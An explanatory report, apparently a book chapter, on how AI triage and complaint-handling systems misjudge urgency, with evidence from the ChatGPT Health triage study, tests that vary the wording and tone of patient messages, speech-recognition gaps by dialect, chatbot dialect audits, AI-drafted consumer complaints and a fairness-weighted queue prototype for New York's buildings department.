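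Most ordinary complaint hotlines probably fall outside these rules, because a report of something like a pothole is not an emergency call. The act has a separate category for essential public benefits and services, and the Commission's examples include software that ranks applications for social housing or home care by urgency. A hotline that ranked such applications would be covered, but a complaint about a landlord's broken boiler is not an application for a benefit. Software that only chooses which office should assess an application is also outside this category, although a complaint sent to the wrong office can wait as long as one given the wrong urgency rating. A police non-emergency line is harder to classify, but the rules would probably apply if its software is meant to pick out emergencies, as Salt Lake County's is.

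Until 2026, the act gave only suppliers of high-risk systems special permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this permission to suppliers and users of other AI systems, where the data are strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A city whose hotline falls outside the high-risk rules could use this permission to check whether its complaint software makes some ethnic groups wait longer, but it does not have to.

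The same law, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements days before they were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The requirements now apply to systems that classify emergency calls from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply for systems already in service by December 2, 2027, unless the design changes significantly. An emergency centre that starts using a model in November 2027 could therefore rank calls with it for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply.

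## Medical triage: missed urgency and the patient's wording

Guey and colleagues showed that details such as a suspect's race could change the models' ratings of police calls, but did not show which ratings were right. In medicine, doctors can often agree on the correct urgency before a model sees the case, because professional guidelines specify which symptoms need an emergency department and which can wait. Researchers can then count how often a model rates a case as less urgent than it is (undertriage) or more urgent than it is (overtriage). In the tests below, the models answered written cases, and nobody's care depended on the result.

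### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They used 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as blood tests, for a total of 60 short case descriptions.

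Three physicians on the team rated every vignette separately, using guidelines from medical societies. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled on a single correct triage level for half of the vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for the rest, which they called edge cases, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg.

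The team then presented each vignette in 16 ways. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played the symptoms down, and whether something made it hard to get care. That produced 960 answers. These are the results for the vignettes with one correct level:

| Correct advice | Answers | Right level | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
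| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

Ramaswamy and colleagues write in their abstract that the most dangerous failures were at the extremes, and give 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. Their table shows that these are the shares ChatGPT Health got right, so the error rates were 65% and 52%. The medical reference service epocrates mistakenly reported 35% and 48% as the error rates in *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The American Academy of Family Physicians gives the correct error rates in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

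The 52% comes from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health undertriaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across all six conditions, it undertriaged in 17% of answers. The same reviewer wrote that the figure of 960 answers overstates the number of real tests, because most of the variations hardly changed the result.

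ChatGPT Health was therefore good at recognising emergencies that were already obvious. In the asthma case, its answers often listed the warning signs but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A complaint about a ceiling that has started to sag poses a similar problem, because the danger is what may happen next.

### How the answer format changes the score

OpenAI told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The test prompt told the model to answer with one of four letters and not to ask clarifying questions, instructions a real patient would not give.

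Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this mattered. They gave the basic version of all 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also rewrote the vignettes in the words a patient might use, without adding or removing facts, and let the models answer some prompts freely:

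| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The emergency column covers only four vignettes, two for each of the original conditions. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into urgency levels. In the rewritten emergencies, every answer they scored as too low told the patient to be seen the same day, which the models counted as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked a sample without seeing those scores doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department. Since asthma accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses, part of the 52% may reflect disagreement among doctors.

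Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. In the original data, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the four basic emergency vignettes, so 25% is the fair figure to compare with their table. They also had to narrow their earlier claim that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. Free text raised accuracy by 6.4 points in a first experiment with 17 cases but lowered it by 3.1 points in the fuller test. The effect could be much larger in a single case. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for one asthma patient in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

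A complaint hotline has to force a single answer too, because each work order needs one priority. About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. The equivalent for a cold flat would be "send someone today if there is a baby or an elderly person". That advice is sensible, but it helps only if someone asks who lives there. If software keeps the main recommendation and drops the condition, a family with a newborn gets the same priority as everyone else.

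### When relatives play the symptoms down

In the test, the odds ratio for a change in triage level was 11.7 when friends or family had minimised the symptoms. The level changed in 32 of 240 answers with the minimising remark (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without it (3.3%). Epocrates described this as a marked shift towards less urgent care, but the odds ratio covers only edge cases and counts changes in either direction. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more.

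The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares two such odds. From these totals alone, the odds rose by a factor of about 4.5. The 11.7 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases, and its margin of error runs from 3.7 to 36.6. In urgent cases with one correct level, undertriage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference was not significant.

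Only 3 of the 480 answers to edge cases fell below the lowest level the physicians accepted, so the remark almost never led to advice they considered unsafe. But in a queue, a drop to a lower acceptable level still means a longer wait. If a cold flat could reasonably be rated "today" or "within two days", a tenant who adds "my husband says it's only the thermostat" might wait a day longer without anyone making a clear mistake. As in the police audit, the ratings shifted most easily when the urgency was open to judgement.

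Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care. In urgent cases with one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 17.0% of answers and white patients in 14.3%. The margin of error for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 7.5, so the true effect could be a large disadvantage for Black patients or none. The team told the peer reviewers that the wide range reflected "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". The prompts also mentioned race only when the patient was Black, a weakness shared by the race pairs in the police audit.

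Irrelevant information had a clearer effect on a safety feature, the crisis-line banner that ChatGPT Health can show to people who describe suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. There were seven scenarios in two versions each, and ten of these 14 vignettes never triggered the banner. Shanghai's hotline, which wants software to detect threats in calls, could test for the same failure by adding unrelated details to a message about self-harm.

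### Changing the tone and the typing

In three studies, Abinitha Gourabathina of MIT and her colleagues changed how a patient's message was written but tried to keep the medical facts the same, as in the police audit's minimal pairs. The questions in all three were whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or referral.

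Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered a little over 200 messages, some from Reddit and some written for invented cancer patients. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a model for medical use. Models can answer the same message differently on a second run, so the researchers subtracted the changes that happened on repeat runs without any rewording. These are the remaining effects on advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

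| Change to the message | Advice changed either way | Switched to "manage at home" | Switched wrongly, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful or dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedged, uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0, not significant | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The margins of error in the last two columns are mostly about two points, so small differences between rows mean little. But dramatic language clearly caused more wrong advice to stay at home than typing errors did. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* gives a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper that range describes changes in either direction.

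The models' overall accuracy on these messages barely changed, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem. When the models were asked whether a patient should see a clinician, most of the rewordings also led them to wrongly advise against a visit more often for women than for men. In a separate diagnosis test on 1,333 cases, typing errors lowered accuracy by about 7 points, whether the model read a full case description or questioned a simulated patient.

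The study has several weak points. A language model wrote the dramatic and hedged versions, a small language model sorted the advice into yes and no, and clinicians' answers were available for only 60% to 80% of the messages. The last two columns of the table count only switches towards less care, and other switches went the opposite way, so these columns do not show whether patients would get less care on balance.

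### Are doctors steadier than models?

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) showed 800 texts to four similar models and to 36 medical students, whom they call clinicians, to find out whether people react to the same changes. The students' agreement with each other was modest (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4). On average, they recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did.

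The researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because of how they measured stability. They used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. A model that never recommended managing at home would score zero, the worst possible result, even though changing the wording never changed its answer. The models in this test almost never recommended managing at home, so they were likely to score low however sensitive they were.

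MedPerturb's result on summaries is more directly relevant to work orders. MedPerturb had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient in a simulated consultation, then summarise the patient's replies. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the original case descriptions, and recommended about 20% fewer resources. The models' overall recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have lost important details, or the students may have found them less alarming. Either could happen when an official reads a three-line machine summary of a call about a cold flat instead of hearing the call. An audit of the model alone would not detect the effect on the official.

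The latest study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a stronger human comparison, with 7,356 ratings from ten physicians who averaged 12 years' experience. The researchers tested GPT-4o and four open models on 6,232 versions of medical cases. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen came within a percentage point of the physicians, while DeepSeek and Google's MedGemma were 12 to 16 points behind.

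The comparison favors the physicians, because each one's vote helped decide the majority answer that counted as correct. Most of the models still recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and often did so even more when the wording changed. A slightly more dramatic tone cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen's by 15.9.

A new tone can also change the medical meaning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewording. These are the average changes in accuracy across two changes of tone and two of gender:

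| Rater | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma | −1.3 |
| Llama | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek | −14.2 |

The physicians' answers changed little partly because the researchers had removed the cases on which the physicians' majority changed, so the models' losses are more informative. Choosing a model by stability alone would have meant choosing MedGemma, which was the least accurate on unaltered cases.

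Small hedges could lead the models to recommend either more care or less. In one case, a patient with stomach pain blamed a spicy lunch. When the patient wrote that they "might have" diarrhoea and constipation instead of stating it plainly, all five models switched to recommending a test or other resource that the physicians thought unnecessary. In another, a cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. After the researchers changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models stopped recommending both a visit and a resource. Most of the physicians wanted both, whichever version they read.

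It would therefore be wrong to tell residents that a dramatic complaint gets faster service or a hesitant one slower service. All three studies come from one research group, mostly used model-written rewordings, and tested models that are now old. They give good reason to check how a new model responds to tone, but we can't use them to predict which callers it will favour.

### How one person's overtriage becomes another's delay

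Overtriage takes up doctors' time that other patients may need. It looks like the safer error when a model advises one person at a time, because a patient who sees a doctor unnecessarily loses an afternoon, while one who wrongly stays at home could die.

Suppose a clinic has 30 appointments today, 20 patients who need to be seen today, and 40 who could wait. If the triage is correct, all 20 urgent patients are seen, with ten appointments to spare. Now suppose the software rates those 20 correctly but also marks half of the other 40 as urgent. Forty people then compete for 30 appointments. If the clinic cannot tell them apart, each has a 75% chance of getting one, so on average five of the 20 urgent patients will not be seen today, even though the software undertriaged nobody.

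If this happens every day and the clinic must eventually see everyone marked urgent, the backlog grows by ten people a day and would fill a whole day's appointments after three days. ChatGPT Health's 65% overtriage rate for people who could stay at home can't be converted directly into such a backlog, because it also counts advice to see a doctor within weeks. But a tool that similarly overrates minor problems could quickly make an urgent label useless.

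Which patients wait longer depends on how the clinic orders those with the same urgency rating. If it goes by arrival time, the delay falls on the urgent patients who contacted it last. City inspectors would face the same choice, and serving the first to report would favour neighbourhoods that report quickly. If the software overrated mainly the complaints of confident or dramatic writers, everyone else would wait longer even if it rated their own complaints correctly, and a test of only their complaints would show no error.

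For the same reason, telling a model to choose the higher urgency level whenever it is in doubt makes complaint triage safe only while the city has spare inspectors.

### Setting the right urgency for a pothole

Housing and street complaints have no equivalent of the medical guidelines. A city's own deadlines come closest, but they partly reflect what the city has chosen to fund.

A city could borrow the medical procedure. Three experienced inspectors could separately rate a sample of old complaints, using written rules about danger, duration and who lives in the building. If their ratings differed by one level, the city could accept both, as the physicians did for half of their vignettes. This should work best within one type of complaint. Inspectors can probably agree that a flat at 8°C with a baby comes before a flat at 17°C. Whether a blocked wheelchair ramp comes before a rat infestation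 is partly a political question, so no panel of experts can settle it for everyone. Even the physicians' answers were open to dispute, as the asthma case shows.

The wording tests are easier to apply to citizen complaints because they do not need a correct answer. If two complaints describe the same leak, one calmly and one dramatically, they should get the same priority, whatever that priority is. The medical percentages should not be applied to complaints, because potholes are simpler than symptoms and hotline software may work from a summary that has already removed the caller's tone.

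Collecting better facts may also reduce the influence of a complaint's tone. Adding measurements cut ChatGPT Health's overtriage of stay-at-home cases from 95.3% to 34.4%, though it did not clearly help with emergencies. A hotline could ask every tenant without heating what the room temperature is, how long the heating has been off and whether anyone in the flat is especially vulnerable. Some tenants have no thermometer, so the hotline should ask another question when a reading is missing rather than lower the complaint's priority.

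A model's stated confidence would probably not show staff which ratings to check. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found no clear link between confidence and accuracy among answers to the same vignette. If a hotline's model behaved the same way, staff who reviewed only its least confident ratings would not find many more mistakes than if they picked complaints at random.

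## Dialect, spelling and AI-drafted text: how wording changes the reading of a complaint

In the medical tests, a dramatic tone or a few typing errors could change a model's advice. Dialect is harder to drop than either, and speech recognition may get a dialect speaker's words wrong. A language model may then misread the words or treat the caller less favourably for using dialect.

### Speech recognition errors by dialect and accent

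Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026). The average error rate was 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones, according to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

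Scott and colleagues tested four commercial transcription systems in 2022 and published the results in 2025. The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama Nation and 23% for Mexican Americans. Each group had only four speakers, and they read from word lists, which are easier to transcribe than a worried phone call. Error rates varied more between systems than between groups. Amazon's system had an error rate of 9% for Black speakers, lower than the other three systems had for white speakers, so a city's choice of supplier could matter more than the average gap between groups.

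Newer software does not reliably close the gap. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems handled worst on average. The mean gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for English with a Vietnamese accent. These gaps are larger than those for a typical accent because they chose the worst case each time. The gap shrank significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it grew again with the latest releases.

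Changing to a newer system can make things worse. In one dataset, the error rate for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with a 2023 system from Meta than with an earlier one from OpenAI. A city that switches suppliers takes the same risk and can't rely on published scores to detect it, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations the developers reported considered a range of accents.

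Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, looked for the features of speech that cause transcription errors. They ran five speech recognition systems on 10,036 utterances by African American speakers and found error rates from 28.5% to 56.4%. The systems were small or old, and some of the recordings date from the 1960s, so a product that a city buys today may do much better. The study also had no white comparison group. It is more useful for showing which sentences are transcribed incorrectly than for its overall error rates.

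Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" and "are", as in "she happy". Error rates were 10 to 14 points higher for utterances that left them out. Some of these errors may be harmless, because software that writes "she is happy" adds a word but keeps the meaning. Speakers of many kinds of English also shorten words, such as "cold" to "col'". This had little effect on the error rate for the whole utterance, but all five systems were less likely to get the shortened word right.

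### How one lost word changes a complaint

Suppose a tenant phones the city and says, "My baby cold. Something wrong with the radiator." The tenant leaves out "is" and pronounces "cold" as "col'", so the transcription software writes "My baby call". A language model that turns the transcript into a work order might recover the meaning, but it might also drop that phrase and write only "radiator fault".

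The wording could mean a rattle or a slow leak. If the city sends someone the same day when a child is at risk and within a week otherwise, one wrong word could make the family wait six more days.

The software got one word in eight wrong. That 12.5% error rate is lower than the 2020 average for white speakers. If the software had dropped "the" instead, the error rate would have been the same, but the work order would have been correct. A city would learn more by counting errors in words that affect urgency, such as "cold", "gas" and "no", than from an average like Shanghai's 90% target. The city could also have the software read the work order back before the call ends, so the tenant can correct it.

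### Testing a chatbot in several dialects

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, set out a way to test whether a chatbot works less well for people who write in certain dialects. It has five steps:

1. Choose a chatbot, and decide whether to test it directly or build a copy.
2. Collect questions that people really ask it, or that its owner recommends.
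3. Rewrite each question in several dialects without changing its meaning. The auditor can also add typing errors or remove punctuation.
4. Send every version to the chatbot, and define what counts as a good answer.
5. Compare the quality of the answers across dialects.

Ideally, people who speak each dialect would write the test questions. Where that costs too much, Harvey and colleagues suggest Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard American English using rules from a linguists' database of 235 features in 51 varieties of English. They advise against asking a language model to do the rewriting, because language models exaggerate dialects.

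Harvey and colleagues tried the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They typed 720 questions into the app in standard American English and five other varieties: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean. They recorded whether each reply expressed uncertainty, for instance by requesting more details, and whether it was wrong. Wrong answers were significantly more common for African American, Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors made the results worse, especially when combined with dialect.

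Many of the errors came from the missing "is". Rufus answered wrongly 6% of the time (6 of 108) when asked "Is this jacket machine washable?" or a similar question about a product. When asked "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 69% of the time (25 of 36) because it searched for other products instead of answering. A city chatbot with the same weakness might respond to "My heat off" with a list of heating programmes and never open a complaint.

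This method requires no access to the model's internals, so a residents' group could use it on a public chatbot such as Denver's Sunny. The software that rates the urgency of hotline calls is harder to test from outside, because callers don't see the rating and invented complaints would waste inspectors' time. The city would have to run the test itself or give auditors a separate copy of the software.

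Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Amazon's Rufus from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions that somebody had posted online as Rufus's own. The copy and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. But the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they could not use it to check whether answers would be correct.

Text rewritten by a program also only approximates how people write. Multi-VALUE left many of the Chicano English questions unchanged, so the lack of a clear gap for that dialect is weak evidence that none exists. Some Appalachian versions had so many changes that Harvey and colleagues had to discard them and generate new ones.

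### Misunderstanding a writer or misjudging one

Rufus failed because it misread the question. A model can also understand the writer and still treat them worse. Harvey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Hofmann and colleagues gave models, including GPT-4, pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models associated the writers of the dialect tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and more crime.

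Harvey and colleagues doubt that dialect alone explains this. The crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions often made the tweets more formal or removed swear words. In more than 10% of pairs, the dialect version contained more swearing than the standard one, and a model might respond badly to swearing in any dialect. In another experiment, by Fleisig and colleagues, speakers of ten varieties of English evaluated replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The speakers found more stereotyping and condescension in the replies to less prestigious dialects.

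An auditor could tell the two problems apart by asking a hotline's model to list the facts in the standard and dialect versions of a complaint. If the standard version yields "no heat, baby in flat" and the dialect version yields "radiator fault", the model has misread the dialect. If the lists match but the urgency ratings differ, the wording has affected the rating.

The two errors also need different remedies. A model that misunderstands complaints needs training on more dialect text, or the system should send the resident a follow-up question. A model that understands complaints but misjudges their urgency could rate them from the list of facts alone, without the original wording. That second remedy could do harm if the model has misunderstood the complaint, because the list would contain the mistake and omit the words that might have revealed it.

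### One complaint in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, November 2026) comes closer to real complaints, though it varies social style rather than dialect. The study used 1,000 complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that passes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies to the firms concerned. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, as if the writers differed in age, education, social class and where they lived. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy or money.

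The systems made slightly more generous decisions for styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status people. The share of cases awarded money differed between groups by less than half a percentage point in every comparison. The largest difference was GPT-4o-mini's education gap of 0.47 points, which is about 5% in relative terms because that system awarded money in only 8.6% of cases.

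Individual decisions were much less stable:

| System | Two versions of a complaint got different decisions on money | Complaints where the 36 versions did not all agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev, which gives a probability for each remedy | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

Both results can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people rewrite their complaints in a more educated style. If 21 of them gain a payment and 17 lose one, the share receiving a payment rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but 38 people get a different decision. An audit that compared only group averages would miss most of these changes.

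Style affected the decisions far less than facts did. For 200 of the complaints, Priest had a model write one version that added a documented bank error and another that recast the problem as the customer's own mistake or as terms the customer had agreed to. The difference between the decisions on these two versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest style gap for the same system. Asking a model about the writer would have been a poor way to find bias. GPT-4o-mini labelled 92% of the texts as written by college-educated people, although half were meant to sound like people with a high school education, and its decisions still varied with style.

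Language models wrote all 36 versions, so even the "high school" texts may be tidier than what people send. The rewriting also changed some facts. When two other models checked a sample, one flagged an important change in 3.3% of the versions and the other in 11.7%. Excluding the flagged versions made little difference to how often GPT-4o-mini's decisions disagreed.

Priest also had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, with almost no loss of sensitivity to facts. But with Jev, rewriting reversed the gaps for age and education, so that younger and less educated styles did better. A city that used this remedy would have to test it with its own model. Some residents would still get a different result by chance, because rewriting did not make individual decisions clearly more stable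 for either system.

### Who drafts complaints with AI, and does it help?

Residents can also change their wording by asking a chatbot to write for them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 17.7% of the text in CFPB complaints by August 2024. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, found a lower share, 9.8% of complaints in March 2024, partly because they counted only complaints that detection software rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written.

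Liang and colleagues estimated that AI use in complaints was higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). Use was also much higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%). Shin and colleagues found that use first spread fastest where more residents speak a language other than English at home, although the difference had mostly disappeared by 2024.

Companies offered some relief, such as money or a corrected record, in 49.3% of complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that probably were not. That gap might exist because AI users differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of AI, Shin and colleagues used two facts about each ZIP code that predict AI use, namely how many households have internet access and how many residents speak another language at home. Assuming these facts affect relief only through AI use, they estimated that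 using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

Shin and colleagues found no significant link between those facts and relief in the period before ChatGPT came out, which supports their assumption. Something else could still have changed in the same areas afterwards. More credit repair companies might have started filing complaints for residents, for example. Three experiments provide separate support. Their 1,010 participants played complaint handlers, and clearer, more professional wording could make them more likely to grant relief even when the facts were the same.

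### A smaller literacy gap, or a new one

Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer" because the people who used it would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. Someone who speaks English as a second language can now send a letter as polished as a lawyer's. If every resident used AI this way, writing skill would matter much less.

Areas with more AI use gain only a small advantage on average. If AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, the 7.3-point difference in use between highly urban and other areas would give urban areas an advantage of about half a point. Areas with fewer graduates would gain less than 0.2 points over the rest. But these averages do not show who uses AI within each area, and in a district with few graduates, the graduates may be the ones using it.

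A city has a limited number of inspectors, so visiting one resident sooner can mean visiting another later, whereas a bank can refund one customer without taking money from another. Suppose 200 equally urgent complaints compete for 100 visits this week, and residents used AI to draft half of them. If polished wording gets those residents 60 of the visits, their chance of a visit this week rises from 50% to 60%, and everyone else's falls to 40%. If everybody used AI, everyone's chance would return to 50%. People without a chatbot would therefore lose most while about half the others have one.

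Polishing a complaint might also backfire. In the Russian agency's letters, formal phrasing with no clear request was a common cause of sorting errors, and chatbots can easily produce such phrasing. They can also change a date or make a hesitant claim sound certain, as some of Priest's rewrites did. AI drafting may help a lot with a long housing complaint, in which the order of events matters, but it probably adds nothing to a short pothole report.

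AI drafting can also affect people who don't use it by increasing the number of complaints. The CFPB received 6.6 million in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 88% concerned credit reporting. The CFPB attributes the growth in these complaints to credit repair companies, social media influencers and "AI tools", among other causes, but does not say how much each contributed.

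The agency has responded by adding checks. People who create an online account must now verify both an email address and a mobile phone number, which is an obstacle for those without a mobile phone. Since February 2026, the site has also warned people not to complain about a credit report until they have formally disputed it with the credit-reporting company. *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), from the consumer group NCLC, objects that the notices make it harder to seek help. A city that received a similar surge of AI-drafted complaints might add checks like these, and the residents least able to pass them may be those who never used AI.

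### When a summary leaves out informal comments

Some complaints reach officials only as part of a summary of many people's views. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, imagines a city council that uses a language model to summarise public comments on a development plan. Sharoff argues that models learn to summarise largely from formal texts, such as news articles and government reports, so they may misread or overlook comments in everyday language. The summary would then favour educated people who know how officials write.

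Sharoff offers this as a plausible scenario and does not test it. The closest evidence in the chapter is a Google DeepMind experiment with 5,734 UK residents, in which a model drafted statements that groups with conflicting opinions could accept. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators, and the revised versions included criticism from minorities, but opinions still tended to move towards the majority's. This shows a risk for unpopular views, but it is weak evidence about informal writing because people can express unpopular views in formal English. Sharoff also thinks a model could help residents by turning their personal stories into the structured arguments that officials expect.

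Ge, Krupnikov and colleagues (2025), in *What does the public want their local government to hear?*, used speech recognition and machine learning to sort by topic 1,559 spoken comments from council meetings in 15 Michigan cities. They did not study the commenters' backgrounds, so the results can't show whether the software handled some groups' comments worse. They also removed comments of fewer than five words, which excludes remarks like "Thanks" but could also exclude complaints like "Fix our heat". San José's analysts similarly dropped one-word requests.

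A council could test Sharoff's argument with its own comments. It could take 100 real comments, add a formal one that raises a new point, and have the model summarise the full set 50 times. It could then repeat this with the same point written in informal English or dialect. If the point appeared in 45 of the first 50 summaries but only 30 of the second 50, the model would be omitting it more often when it was worded informally.

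## New York's buildings department: a proposal to write fairness into the queue

*Scaling the Queue*, which Irene Aldridge and colleagues at Cornell Tech published in May 2026, describes a prototype for New York City's buildings department. The department handles complaints about boilers, cranes, scaffolds, lifts and other hazards. The prototype tries to make fairness part of what the software learns, whereas the tests of dialect and wording look for unfairness in software that already exists.

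The New York City Department of Buildings received 20,028 emergency complaints and 75,932 non-emergency ones in the year to June 2025. From July to October 2025, it responded to emergencies in an average of 0.3 days and to non-emergencies in an average of 21.2 days, up from 15 days a year earlier. The non-emergency average is well within the department's 40-day target, but it took a first step within 40 days on only 34% of complaints about owners who fail to maintain their buildings. The department blames the longer waits mainly on lift complaints, because the unit that handles them is short of money and staff. The wider staff shortage began during the pandemic and was still critical when a building collapsed in Flatbush, Brooklyn, according to CBS News' *Staff shortages at DOB and DOI call into question the safety*.

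### A score for every decision

Aldridge and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than a language model. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries different actions on simulated or past cases, receives a score called a reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Depending on the type of complaint, this agent can escalate it, batch it with similar ones, defer it or send an inspector at once. It does not read the complaint. For boilers, it uses seven numbers, including whether the complaint is a repeat, whether the boiler is high-pressure and how risky the neighbourhood is. Staff would receive its choice as a recommendation.

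The design still matters for language models, because a language model could read the complaints and supply those numbers, and developers also train language models with rewards. Any software that orders a queue needs some definition of a good result. If that definition covers only speed and cost, the software can score well while complaints from one area keep waiting.

The reward in *Scaling the Queue* has four parts:

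reward = α₁ × speed − α₂ × cost + α₃ × fairness + α₄ × housing retention

The weights (α₁ to α₄) add up to one, so a city that gives fairness more weight must give something else less. Aldridge and colleagues included housing retention (people keeping their homes) after talking to tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn. They recommend that the city publish its weights so the public can debate them. A 2022 law would already require the department to list such a tool in a yearly report, and the report for 2025 covered 86 tools at 19 agencies, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026).

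The fairness part compares the richest two-fifths of census tracts with the poorest two-fifths:

fairness = −| correct escalations ÷ estimated problems (richer areas) − correct escalations ÷ estimated problems (poorer areas) |

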